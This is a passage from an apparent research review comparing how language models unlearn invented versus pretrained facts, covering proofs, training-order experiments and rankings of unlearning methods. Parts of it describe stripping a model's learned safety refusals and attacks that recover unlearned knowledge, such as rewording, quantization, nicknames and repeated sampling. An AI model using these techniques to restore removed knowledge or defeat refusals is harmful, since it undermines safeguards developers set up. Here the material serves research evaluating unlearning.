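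A more general result helps explain why saved weights are so useful. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies methods that receive only the trained model and the forget set. It proves that such methods can't always match retraining, because different datasets can produce the same model but require different results after the same deletion. For example, a model that stores only the smallest number in its training data will store 3 whether it is trained on 3, 5 and 9 or on 3, 8 and 9. After 3 is deleted, the model should store 5 in the first case and 8 in the second, but the unlearning method receives the same model and forget set in both cases, so it can't determine which number is correct.

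Radić and colleagues conclude that the method needs something extra, such as retained data or a record of the training, unless the model has memorized more than it otherwise would. Weights saved before fine-tuning are such a record. So the advantage of injected facts in Part I comes from what the developer saved rather than from how the model stores the facts.

Weights that solve the problem can also exist for pretrained facts. Hubble's standard model, for example, lacks the planted biographies but is just as capable. This is consistent with Part II, because its assumptions hold only near $\theta_0$ and a separately trained model is probably far from there. Part II's lower bound therefore applies only to methods that make fairly small changes to the weights.

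### Does every change to the weights do harm?

Part II depends most on its third assumption, the quadratic penalty. Chew and colleagues say it formalizes the intuition that pretrained knowledge is entangled with other useful knowledge. However, the assumption requires every change to the weights to harm held-out knowledge, regardless of whether the change removes facts about a celebrity or adds facts about a fictitious author. The proof therefore assumes most of what it is meant to show. If the weights can move in even one direction without affecting the held-out score, $\mu$ has to be zero and the proof no longer guarantees any minimum harm. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong and call the bound a conditional result.

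Harmless directions may be common. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random changes to models' weights and found that benchmark scores stayed the same until the changes reached a certain size, then collapsed. For Qwen2.5-7B at one level of noise, they estimate with 99% confidence that over 90% of directions leave the score on a safety benchmark unchanged.

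However, this doesn't test the assumption directly, because Chen and colleagues counted answers as right or wrong, while the proof needs a score that changes smoothly. They report no such flat region for scores based on likelihood. They also found directions in which a small change to the weights ruined all of a model's abilities. Unlearning doesn't move the weights at random, so it may do much more harm than a typical random change of the same size.

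*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) handles entanglement more explicitly in a proof about image generators. It introduces a number $\kappa$ for how entangled a concept is with its neighbors. If $e$ measures how much of the concept survives, then the damage to neighboring concepts is at least

$$\frac{\kappa(1 - e)}{L}$$

where $L$ is a constant. If $\kappa$ is positive, no method can erase the concept perfectly without harming its neighbors. If $\kappa$ is zero, the formula sets no minimum. The results of thirteen unlearning methods were consistent with this limit. A bound of this form leaves open whether pretrained facts are more entangled than injected ones, which researchers would then have to measure.

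Experimental evidence also suggests that entanglement increases the collateral damage from unlearning. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small models on English Wikipedia. For part of the training, they let articles on biology change only a small, dedicated set of weights. The longer they did this, the more separately the model represented biology and other subjects. They then applied three unlearning methods to remove knowledge of biology.

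At the same level of forgetting, the ordinary model lost about four times as much other knowledge as the least entangled models under two of the methods, including RMU, but only about 1.3 times as much under the third. All six models had learned biology in pretraining, so the amount of other knowledge lost when removing pretrained knowledge can vary fourfold even when the stage of training is the same. Wybitul and colleagues note that their training procedure may also have changed other properties of the models, and they removed a whole subject rather than individual facts.

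A fact entangled with many others can still be easy to unlearn. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) found that models were better at recalling facts with many strong connections to other facts, with average correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After gradient ascent with a KL penalty, the correlation became negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, meaning that more connected facts were now less likely to be recalled. The suggested reason is that these facts share weights with many others in the forget set, so the unlearning updates change those weights repeatedly. Entanglement may therefore increase the damage to other knowledge without slowing the removal of the target fact.

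### Why the order of training matters

Yu and colleagues ask whether the same unlearning method can work equally well on two models trained on the same data in different orders. They do not compare injected and pretrained facts. Their proof uses a linear model, in which each prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. Training has two stages, each fitting one dataset while penalizing changes to the previous weights. Because the model has more weights than it needs, many settings of the weights fit the data, and the two orders almost always lead to different ones.

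Suppose the forget set has $k$ examples with inputs $X$ and correct outputs $y$. One step of gradient ascent changes the weights to

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{2\eta}{k}X^\top(X\theta_t - y)$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. Now subtract the update for one model from the update for the other. The outputs $y$ cancel, and the difference $\Delta_t$ between the two sets of weights after $t$ steps is

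$$\Delta_t = \left(I + \frac{2\eta}{k}X^\top X\right)^t \Delta_0$$

In directions that affect predictions on the forget set, each step multiplies the difference between the two models by more than 1. If the factor is 1.1, a difference of 0.01 grows to about 1.2 after 50 steps. In all other directions, the difference stays the same. Yu and colleagues prove that the two models' predictions on new data also diverge exponentially, so at most one of the models can stay close to a given reference model.

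The result is only a limited argument against unlearning. In this linear model, gradient ascent multiplies the errors on the forget set by the same kind of factor at each step, so either model would move far from the reference model if unlearning went on long enough. The proof also covers only "local" methods, which use only gradients from the forget set, so it doesn't apply to gradient difference.

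Yu and colleagues also assume that the unlearning method has no information about the order of training. Some of that information might be recoverable from the model. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model in six stages and found that the model's average activations for material from each stage lay along a straight line, in the order of training.

### The recency effect

Yu and colleagues tested their idea on five Llama and Qwen models with between 1 billion and 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA on four datasets, one after another:

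- general instructions and responses;
- TOFU's questions about fictitious authors;
- math problems with worked solutions;
- refusals of unsafe requests, all starting with "Sorry, I cannot assist you".

The refusals were the forget set. Yu and colleagues trained four versions of each model, with the refusals first, second, third or last, and kept the other three stages in the same order. All four versions would therefore have the same reference model, one trained without the refusals.

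They then unlearned the refusals with gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO, in one pass through the 4,500 examples. Their forget score is the fall in the average log-probability of the refusal phrase and 20 similar phrases. The table shows the scores for gradient ascent. Unlearning used half the learning rate for the two largest models, so scores are comparable within a row but not between all rows.

| Model | Refusals learned first | Second | Third | Last |
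|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | 7.893 | 5.341 | 6.346 | 0.178 |
| Llama, 8B | 14.851 | 7.203 | 8.217 | 2.920 |
| Llama, 13B | 0.475 | 0.330 | 0.621 | 0.146 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 5.330 | 10.082 | 8.143 | 0.547 |
| Qwen, 14B | 0.119 | 1.368 | 2.704 | −0.855 |

In every row, the models forgot refusals most slowly when they had learned them last. For the smallest Llama, a score of 0.178 means the typical probability of a refusal fell by about 16%, while 5.341 means it fell by a factor of about 200. In the largest Qwen model, refusals learned last became more likely. Yu and colleagues call this pattern the recency effect.

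Across all three methods, refusals learned last had the lowest score in 13 of 15 cases. Both exceptions are Qwen models unlearned with SimNPO, where refusals learned first had the lowest score. Yu and colleagues mention only one of them. Scores also don't rise steadily the earlier the refusals were learned. In the largest Qwen model, for example, gradient ascent barely affected refusals learned first but removed those learned second and third more effectively. The main difference is between refusals that were followed by further training and those learned last.

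The effect held in Qwen-1.5B across several learning rates, but in Llama it held only at the higher ones. Models that forgot more slowly often had less damage to their other knowledge, so some of them may have changed less overall. At a high learning rate, however, the Qwen-1.5B model that had learned the refusals last forgot them most slowly and also suffered the most damage to its other knowledge.

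The order of training can affect how deeply a model forgets. Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on three responses to each of 40 unsafe requests: a refusal and two differently worded answers that complied. They tried all six orders, then unlearned one of the two compliant wordings. The other wording became less likely than the refusal only in the two orders where the model had learned the unlearned wording first. This is weak evidence, from one model and 40 requests, that later training makes older material easier to remove.

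### Why might recent material be harder to remove?

Yu and colleagues suggest that models struggle to forget material they have been overtrained on. The learning rate falls toward the end of each stage, which lets the model settle into a close fit to that stage's data. If no further stage follows, this close fit is intact when unlearning begins. They found the same effect with two learning-rate schedules, but both end with a low rate, so the result doesn't test the explanation.

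Their linear model makes the idea more precise. Suppose the forget set is all the data from the last stage, and let $c$ be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the previous weights $\theta_{\text{prev}}$. At the end of that stage, the pull of the data and the pull of the penalty cancel out, so

$$X^\top(X\theta - y) = c\,(\theta_{\text{prev}} - \theta)$$

The left side is the direction of the first gradient-ascent step, which therefore points straight back to the weights from before the last stage, as we would expect if unlearning were fine-tuning in reverse. But when $c$ is small, the model fits the data closely and this first step is tiny. Later steps grow and can turn in other directions, and gradient ascent has no rule for stopping near the old weights.

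Small initial errors can cause a long delay. If each step multiplies the error by 1.1, an error of 0.01 takes 49 steps to exceed 1, while an error of 0.1 takes 25. Training on other data after the forget set would tend to increase the initial error and so shorten the delay. But in TOFU the forget set is only a small part of the last stage, so the first step would not usually point straight back to the old weights.

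Language models are not linear, but a similar delay would fit Borisiuk and colleagues' results after full fine-tuning. Research on image classifiers is also consistent with this. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024), the unlearned and retrained models disagreed on about 7% to 15% of predictions when the forget set was strongly memorized, but on 3% to 5% when it was weakly memorized.

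Starting probability can't be the whole explanation. For two of the Llama models, Yu and colleagues found versions that made almost identical predictions before unlearning but diverged once it began.

Later training can also weaken injected facts before any unlearning. Rezaei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU and then on about 20 million tokens of ordinary web text. Afterward, the true answer was no longer the closest match for 48% of the questions about the authors to be removed. The figure was 5% in a similar model that wasn't trained on the web text, although that test covered fewer authors. The model trained on web text had also lost much of what it had learned about the authors to be kept.

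### Can both results be true?

The recency effect may be compatible with the GEMMU curves, in which newly injected concepts disappeared faster than pretrained ones. Recently injected facts could be harder to remove than slightly older injected facts and still be easier to remove than pretrained ones. Yu and colleagues compared only stages of fine-tuning, and even the refusals trained first came after pretraining, so their results don't show whether a model would forget a pretrained fact faster or slower than any of these refusals.

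We also can't assume that the recency effect extends back to pretraining and makes the oldest facts the easiest to remove. The refusals appeared in only one stage of training, but Hubble's timing runs suggest that the early facts a finished model can still recall are probably those that kept reappearing in the data.

The two papers also study different targets. Yu and colleagues removed a behavior, a stock phrase that opened thousands of responses, and a model may become more certain of such a phrase than of any single fact about an author. The model can also stop using the phrase without losing any factual knowledge. Their fine-tuning included the TOFU authors, but they used these only to measure collateral damage. Repeating the experiment with the TOFU authors as the forget set would show whether the recency effect applies to injected facts.

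The lack of a retain set may also matter. Yu and colleagues suggest that recently learned material is hard to forget because no training on other data comes between learning it and unlearning it. Gradient difference trains on other data during unlearning, so it might reduce the recency effect, but they did not test this.

Recent facts are therefore easy to remove in one narrow sense, because a developer who saved the earlier weights, and doesn't need anything else the model has learned since, can remove the facts completely by restoring them. Neither proof shows that recent facts are easier to remove for methods that start from the final weights. Part II's result on the difficulty of removing pretrained facts rests on an assumption about how sensitive the weights are and doesn't depend on the age of a fact. The experiments on training order suggest that, among things a model learns in fine-tuning,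 the most recent are usually the hardest to remove.

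## What success on invented facts says about real ones

Anyone choosing a method to remove facts about a real person from a model will find many published results for TOFU's invented authors but fewer for real people. The results for invented authors could carry over in three ways. A method's score on invented authors might predict its score on real people. Even if every method scores higher on invented authors, the methods might still rank in the same order on real people. And if a method makes invented facts hard to recover, it might do the same for real facts.

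### Do the scores carry over?

*Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* comes closest to a like-for-like comparison of real and invented people. Its researchers removed 30 real people, one at a time, from Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They also fine-tuned both models on 20 of TOFU's invented authors and removed each of those. They tested whether a model could name a person from a description and whether it could complete facts about the person, using only questions it had answered correctly before unlearning.

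Gradient ascent lowered both scores for the target to zero in every case. The table shows the damage to other knowledge. General ability is the average score on seven standard tests.

| Model and targets | Other people the model could still name | Facts about other people it could still complete | Change in general ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, real | 9.3% | 12.4% | −17.2 |
| Mistral, invented | 38.9% | 67.9% | −2.6 |
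| Llama, real | 11.6% | 20.6% | −14.6 |
| Llama, invented | 6.7% | 4.1% | −9.0 |

Both models lost more general ability when the targets were real, and the same happened with NPO and with both versions of the researchers' own method. Mistral's knowledge of other people was also damaged much more by unlearning real targets, but Llama's was damaged more by unlearning invented ones. The forget set for a real person was a whole Wikipedia page, while an invented author's was 20 short answers, so the amount of text may explain part of the difference.

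Scores for real and invented facts can also start from different levels. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines several measures into a forgetting score from 0 to 100. Before any unlearning, this score was 37 for real people and 3 for TOFU's invented authors, probably because fine-tuning had made the exact TOFU answers very likely. NPO with a retain set raised the scores to 71 for real people and 73 for the invented authors, so the score for the invented authors rose about twice as much.

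The same NPO runs lowered the score for other knowledge from 76 to 57 in the TOFU test and from 61 to 21 in the test on real people. However, the TOFU figure includes general facts about the world, while the real-people figure covers only people comparable to the targets. The two tests probably also used different models, since the one in the real-people test solved 75.5% of a set of grade-school math problems, far more than Llama-2-7B can.

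A method can score almost perfectly on TOFU and still not fully remove a model's knowledge of real people. Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, report a forget quality of 0.99 for removing 20 of TOFU's invented authors from Llama-2-7B, with no loss of utility. They also tried to remove Ariana Grande, Beyoncé, Kanye West and Taylor Swift from Llama-3.1-8B and tested the result with RWKU's prompts. The average ROUGE-L score fell from 0.74 to 0.36 on direct questions, but only from 0.79 to 0.60 on fill-in-the-blank sentences.

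Real facts don't always produce worse scores. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, measure how far a method falls short of a perfect result:

$$D = 100\sqrt{F^2 + (1 - R)^2}$$

Here $F$ and $R$ are the shares of the reference answers' words that appear in the model's answers to forget-set and retain-set questions. On TOFU, their method left Llama-2-7B with a $D$ of 14.9. They also removed single real facts, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, and got $F = 0$ and $R = 0.98$, for a $D$ of about 2. One real fact is a much smaller target than an invented author. The answer format also affects $D$, because TOFU's answers are full sentences and the model's refusals repeat words from the question, so even a successful refusal shares words with the reference answer.

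Adding the invented facts by fine-tuning makes unlearning harder to measure. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, points out that fine-tuned models tend to forget, so some apparent unlearning may be ordinary forgetting. Fine-tuning on a small invented dataset can also overfit the model and lower its scores on real questions, which makes it hard to tell how much damage the unlearning did.

### GEMMU's ranking on real concepts

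A ranking of methods is more likely to hold than their scores, because it can stay the same when every target gets harder. Chew and colleagues ranked nine methods on GEMMU's real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. They tuned each method separately and tested it on new images and reworded questions. A method's rank depends on the model's average score on concepts it should keep, minus its average on concepts it should forget. The table gives this difference in points, calculated from their results, with the rank in brackets.

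| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 60.9 (1) | 53.6 (2) |
| SCRUB | 31.1 (4) | 59.0 (1) |
| "I don't know" training | 34.4 (2) | 31.4 (3) |
| KL variant | 34.0 (3) | 0.6 (7) |
| RMU | 17.9 (5) | 31.3 (4) |
| MANU | 4.2 (6) | 21.6 (5) |
| LLMU | 1.6 (7) | 1.2 (6) |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 (8) | −0.6 (8) |
| NPO | −0.1 (9) | −1.2 (9) |

SCRUB trains the model to move away from its original predictions on the forget set and stay close to them on the retain set. MANU removes neurons that are more important for the forget set than for the retain set. LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on unrelated answers.

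Chew and colleagues conclude that the two strongest methods, gradient difference and SCRUB, are among the oldest and simplest. This is clear for gradient difference but less clear for SCRUB, which ranked first on Qwen and fourth on LLaVA. Across the two models, "I don't know" training did about as well as SCRUB. Gradient ascent and NPO ranked at the bottom, which is less surprising given that neither had a retain set here. Both methods damaged the two groups of concepts about equally.

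The newer MANU outperformed gradient difference on MLLMU-Bench, which uses fictional people added by fine-tuning. On GEMMU, which uses real concepts, it trailed by 57 points on LLaVA and 32 on Qwen. This is the clearest reversal between invented and real facts, but the type of target was not the only difference. MLLMU-Bench used the same settings for every method and only partly separated its training examples from its test examples. Tuning the settings alone could reverse a ranking, as it did for RMU and the KL variant on the same real concepts.

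The scoring may also favor gradient difference, because this method trains on the retained concepts and the test questions cover the same facts in other words. On LLaVA, it raised the average score on these concepts from 57 to 63, while "I don't know" training raised it to 71. The ranking therefore partly rewards teaching the model new things. On Qwen, however, gradient difference lowered the retained score from 71 to 61 and still ranked far above MANU.

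### Methods tested on both kinds of fact

Several research teams have tested a new method on both injected and pretrained facts in the same paper. LUNAR, the method of Shen and colleagues, changes the model's activations at a chosen layer. The researchers average the activations over questions that the model declines to answer, such as questions about imaginary countries, and subtract the average over the forget set:

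$$r = \bar{a}_{\text{declined}} - \bar{a}_{\text{forget}}$$

They then retrain one weight matrix so that each forget-set question produces its old activations plus $r$. This leads the model to reply that it can't answer.

The knowledge-triplet method has the model write what it can recall about the target, both in sentences and as subject-relation-object triplets. The method then applies gradient ascent or NPO to this text. It prompts the model for new facts on every pass, so later passes can cover what earlier ones missed.

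Mahmood and colleagues look for a direction in the activations that distinguishes the target from other people. They suppress that direction and train a LoRA update to reproduce the resulting answers.

Zare Zade and colleagues make a copy of the model in which each token draws more evenly on all the earlier ones. This weakens the model's recall of facts more than its grammar. They then train the original model to imitate the copy on the forget set.

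*KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pushes forget-set activations away from their original direction and limits weight changes to directions that have little effect on the retain set. Its injected material is the real text in MUSE, and its pretrained material is the hazardous knowledge in WMDP.

| Method | Injected facts | Pretrained facts | Does the order of methods hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
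| LUNAR (Shen and colleagues) | Distance from a perfect result: 14.9; next best 15.2 | About 2, on single facts | Unknown, because no other method was run on the real facts |
| Knowledge triplets (*Concept Unlearning*) | Other people still named: 72%; gradient ascent 39% | 70%; gradient ascent 9% | The new method leads on both |
| Activation signatures (Mahmood and colleagues) | Forget quality: 0.99; SimNPO 0.45 | Answers that name the target: 1%; SimNPO 73% | The new method leads on both, but SimNPO drops from second to last |
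| Attention smoothing (Zare Zade and colleagues) | Average of forgetting and utility: 76; best rival 68 | 68; best rival 65 | Mostly |
| KUDA (Fang and colleagues) | Forgetting of news, from 0 to 1: 0.92; SimNPO 0.74; RMU 0.16 | 0.89; RMU 0.87; SimNPO 0.57 | KUDA does well on both, but SimNPO and RMU change places |

The knowledge-triplet figures are for Mistral with gradient ascent. In the four papers that compare methods on both kinds of fact, each paper's new method did well on both. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) also reports the best overall scores on TOFU and WMDP for its own method. These results count against dismissing invented targets altogether, because a method that works only on recently injected facts should have failed on facts learned in pretraining. But researchers mostly publish methods that outperform others, and they usually put more effort into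 tuning their own, so the ranking of the older methods is better evidence.

In Zare Zade and colleagues' tests, seven methods ranked in a fairly similar order on invented and real facts. Attention smoothing came first both for 20 TOFU authors and for real people, and an improved form of "I don't know" training came second. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) had proposed making the model as uncertain as possible about each next token, and this method swapped third and fourth place with NPO. Gradient difference rose from last for the TOFU authors to fifth for real people.

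The ranking of the methods also changes within TOFU. The maximum-uncertainty method ranked second for removing ten authors but fourth for removing 20, so the number of authors affected the ranking about as much as whether they were real. Attention smoothing's lead over its best rival changed more, shrinking from eight points on TOFU to two on real people.

SimNPO's fall in Mahmood and colleagues' paper is weaker evidence than it looks that rankings don't carry over. They took its TOFU score from an earlier paper, but for real people they ran the method themselves with published settings. Their SimNPO model's activations had barely moved from the original model's, which suggests that the settings were too weak for this task.

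Fang and colleagues' reversal is harder to explain this way, since they ran the methods themselves on both benchmarks. Of the five methods compared in the table, SimNPO ranked second on both MUSE datasets, behind KUDA and ahead of RMU, gradient ascent and NPO, but it was the worst at forgetting on WMDP. RMU made the model forget far more there and also preserved more of its general knowledge. The material in both benchmarks is real, so invented content can't be the cause. The cause could be when the model learned the material, or that MUSE tests removing particular texts while WMDP tests removing a whole subject. RMU may also have done better on WMDP because its developers designed it for that benchmark.

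A good result on TOFU is a reason to test a method on facts about real people, but it is a poor basis for choosing between two methods with similar TOFU scores.

### Does resistance to recovery carry over?

Researchers who test a method on both kinds of fact often run their attacks only on the facts added by fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues attacked LUNAR on a dataset of invented contracts between invented companies, which the models had learned in fine-tuning. They reworded questions, skipped the altered layers and rounded the weights to four bits, and the models' answers never shared more than about 17% of the correct answers' words. Fang and colleagues used MUSE to show that certain prompts bring back knowledge after RMU but not after KUDA. Deeb and Roger's warning about fine-tuned facts applies directly to such evidence.

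Mahmood and colleagues later ran LUNAR on real people in Llama-3.1-8B and tried to recover the facts with nicknames, descriptions, other languages and simulated conversations. These attempts succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 64% on the model before unlearning. In this test, LUNAR showed none of the resistance it had shown on invented facts. The settings may again have been unsuitable, since LUNAR had hardly changed the model's activations.

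Another of their measures is unfair to LUNAR because it counts any answer that contains the target's name as a leak. This gives LUNAR a leak rate of 56%, but its refusals are meant to mention the subject of the question, as in "I cannot determine the effective date of the contract between" two named companies. Some of those leaks may be refusals that worked as intended.

Resistance to unlearning can vary between models even when the target people and the method stay the same. Mahmood and colleagues measured the probability a model gave to words associated with the target in the first ten tokens of its answer, before and after unlearning. Their method raised this probability to 11 times its original level in an 8-billion-weight Qwen model, but cut it to 0.035 times in a 14-billion-weight one. Both models named the target in fewer than 4% of their answers, so a test that looked only at the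 answers would have missed the difference.

In a similar example from GEMMU, RMU left Qwen3-VL answering only 2.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly when a picture showed the concept, but 83.9% when the question named it. The model had lost the link between the picture and the concept but kept what it had learned about the concept.

Failure on invented facts seems to be a more reliable guide to how a method will handle real ones than success is. *Leak@k* (2025) samples many answers to each question instead of taking only the most likely one. It tests TOFU, MUSE's news articles and WMDP this way, and concludes that unlearning does not make models forget under repeated sampling. If a method can't keep facts about two invented authors out of repeated answers, there is little reason to trust it to remove facts about a celebrity.

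Invented facts make it easier to test whether a model can recover unlearned knowledge. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* warns that retraining can itself teach a model about the forget set. With invented facts, researchers can control for this by comparing against a reference model that never learned them. They have no such model for facts about a celebrity, so they may mistake new learning for recovered knowledge.

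### The case for and against invented targets

Researchers began testing unlearning on invented facts to avoid problems with real ones. *LACUNA* (2026) describes early tests on Harry Potter, celebrities and hazardous knowledge as realistic, but notes that they gave researchers little control over factors such as how often a model had encountered the material to be unlearned. With invented facts, researchers can control that exposure and have an exact record of what the model learned.

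Synthetic authors also avoid privacy concerns, as *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* notes. A benchmark about real private individuals would have to publish the kind of details they want removed.

If the aim is to match a model that never learned the facts, there is a strong argument for using invented facts, because training such a reference model takes little compute. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* questions this aim, arguing that such a model behaves unpredictably and that imitating it risks making the unlearned model invent answers. It recommends that the unlearned model avoid the topic or say that it doesn't know. For developers who want that behavior, a reference model is less useful for judging answers, though it can still help detect leftover knowledge.

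Invented facts are also a fair stand-in for private data that an organization has added to a model through fine-tuning. *Machine Unlearning of Pre-trained Large Language Models* argues that unlearning matters less at this stage, because developers can often just repeat the fine-tuning without the unwanted data, and that the real challenge is unlearning knowledge from pretraining.

The reply is convincing for a company that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand documents and receives an occasional deletion request. It is weaker if requests arrive every day, the company has trained the model on billions of tokens, or it no longer has the data. Zare Zade and colleagues simulated repeated requests by removing TOFU's invented authors in batches of 20 until only a tenth remained. Their method kept its average score near 75, while gradient difference collapsed immediately. Invented facts are a reasonable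 test for a company in this position, but they don't show how well a method will handle a request about someone in the pretraining data.

### Repairing the tests

Each of the main proposals for improving these tests fixes a different weakness.

| Repair | Extra cost | What it fixes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary the wording of injected facts | More generated text and fine-tuning | Dependence on one phrasing | The model still learns the facts late, and they have few links to other knowledge |
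| Plant facts in pretraining | A new pretraining run, unless suitable models are already public | Late learning | The facts still have few links to other knowledge |
| Choose real people the model already knows | A round of screening questions | Late learning and missing links | No reference model or full list of facts, and a bias toward famous people |
| Report both kinds of target | Roughly twice as many experiments | Reliance on one type of target | The cause of any difference, unless everything else matches |

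Varying the wording of the invented facts is the easiest change for anyone already using TOFU. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that this makes little difference to how hard facts are to remove, and that putting facts to remove and facts to keep in the same text would matter more. With either change, the model learns the invented facts in fine-tuning rather than in pretraining.

Planting facts in pretraining removes that problem. It is expensive at Hubble's scale, but small models are enough for some questions. *Behemoth* (2026) trains models entirely on synthetic data instead of real language, where researchers have less control over how text splits into tokens. This makes the experiment cleaner but even less like a request to unlearn facts about a real person.

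For real people, researchers first have to check what the model has learned, as *PULSE* did with its celebrities. Zare Zade and colleagues also did this, and they took the forget set from the model's own output, as *RWKU* did. That output can be incomplete. In the knowledge-triplet experiments, Mistral listed only 38% of the facts it could recall about a target when asked directly. Asking about one type of relation at a time, such as birthplace or occupation, raised this to 88%. The share of facts about other people that survived unlearning also rose, from 84% to 89%. So even when the targets are real, a better inventory of the model's knowledge can reduce the loss of facts about other people.

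*Machine Unlearning of Pre-trained Large Language Models* offers a partial substitute for the missing reference model. It assumes that a model retrained without certain documents would predict them about as well as the original model predicts new documents of the same kind. Yi-6B predicted 55.3% of tokens correctly in 100 books from its training data and 50.7% in unseen books, so the target for unlearning was 50.7%. Gradient ascent combined with training on similar books lowered accuracy on the 100 books to 50.1%, and the model's MMLU score fell by only 0.3 points.

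This estimate takes almost no work, but it is reliable only if the new documents are as predictable as the old ones. It can also show that there is little to remove. On 500 scientific papers, for example, the model's accuracy was 69.0% both for papers it had trained on and for unseen ones. The estimate applies to documents rather than people, because no collection of unseen text shows what a model would say about Stephen King if it had never learned about him.

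The most practical fix is to report results for each new method on both invented and real facts, using the same model, tuning effort and scoring. Most papers that report both changed at least one of these. Ranking GEMMU's nine methods separately on its real and invented people and landmarks, with equally thorough tuning, would show whether MANU fell because the target changed or because the test conditions did.
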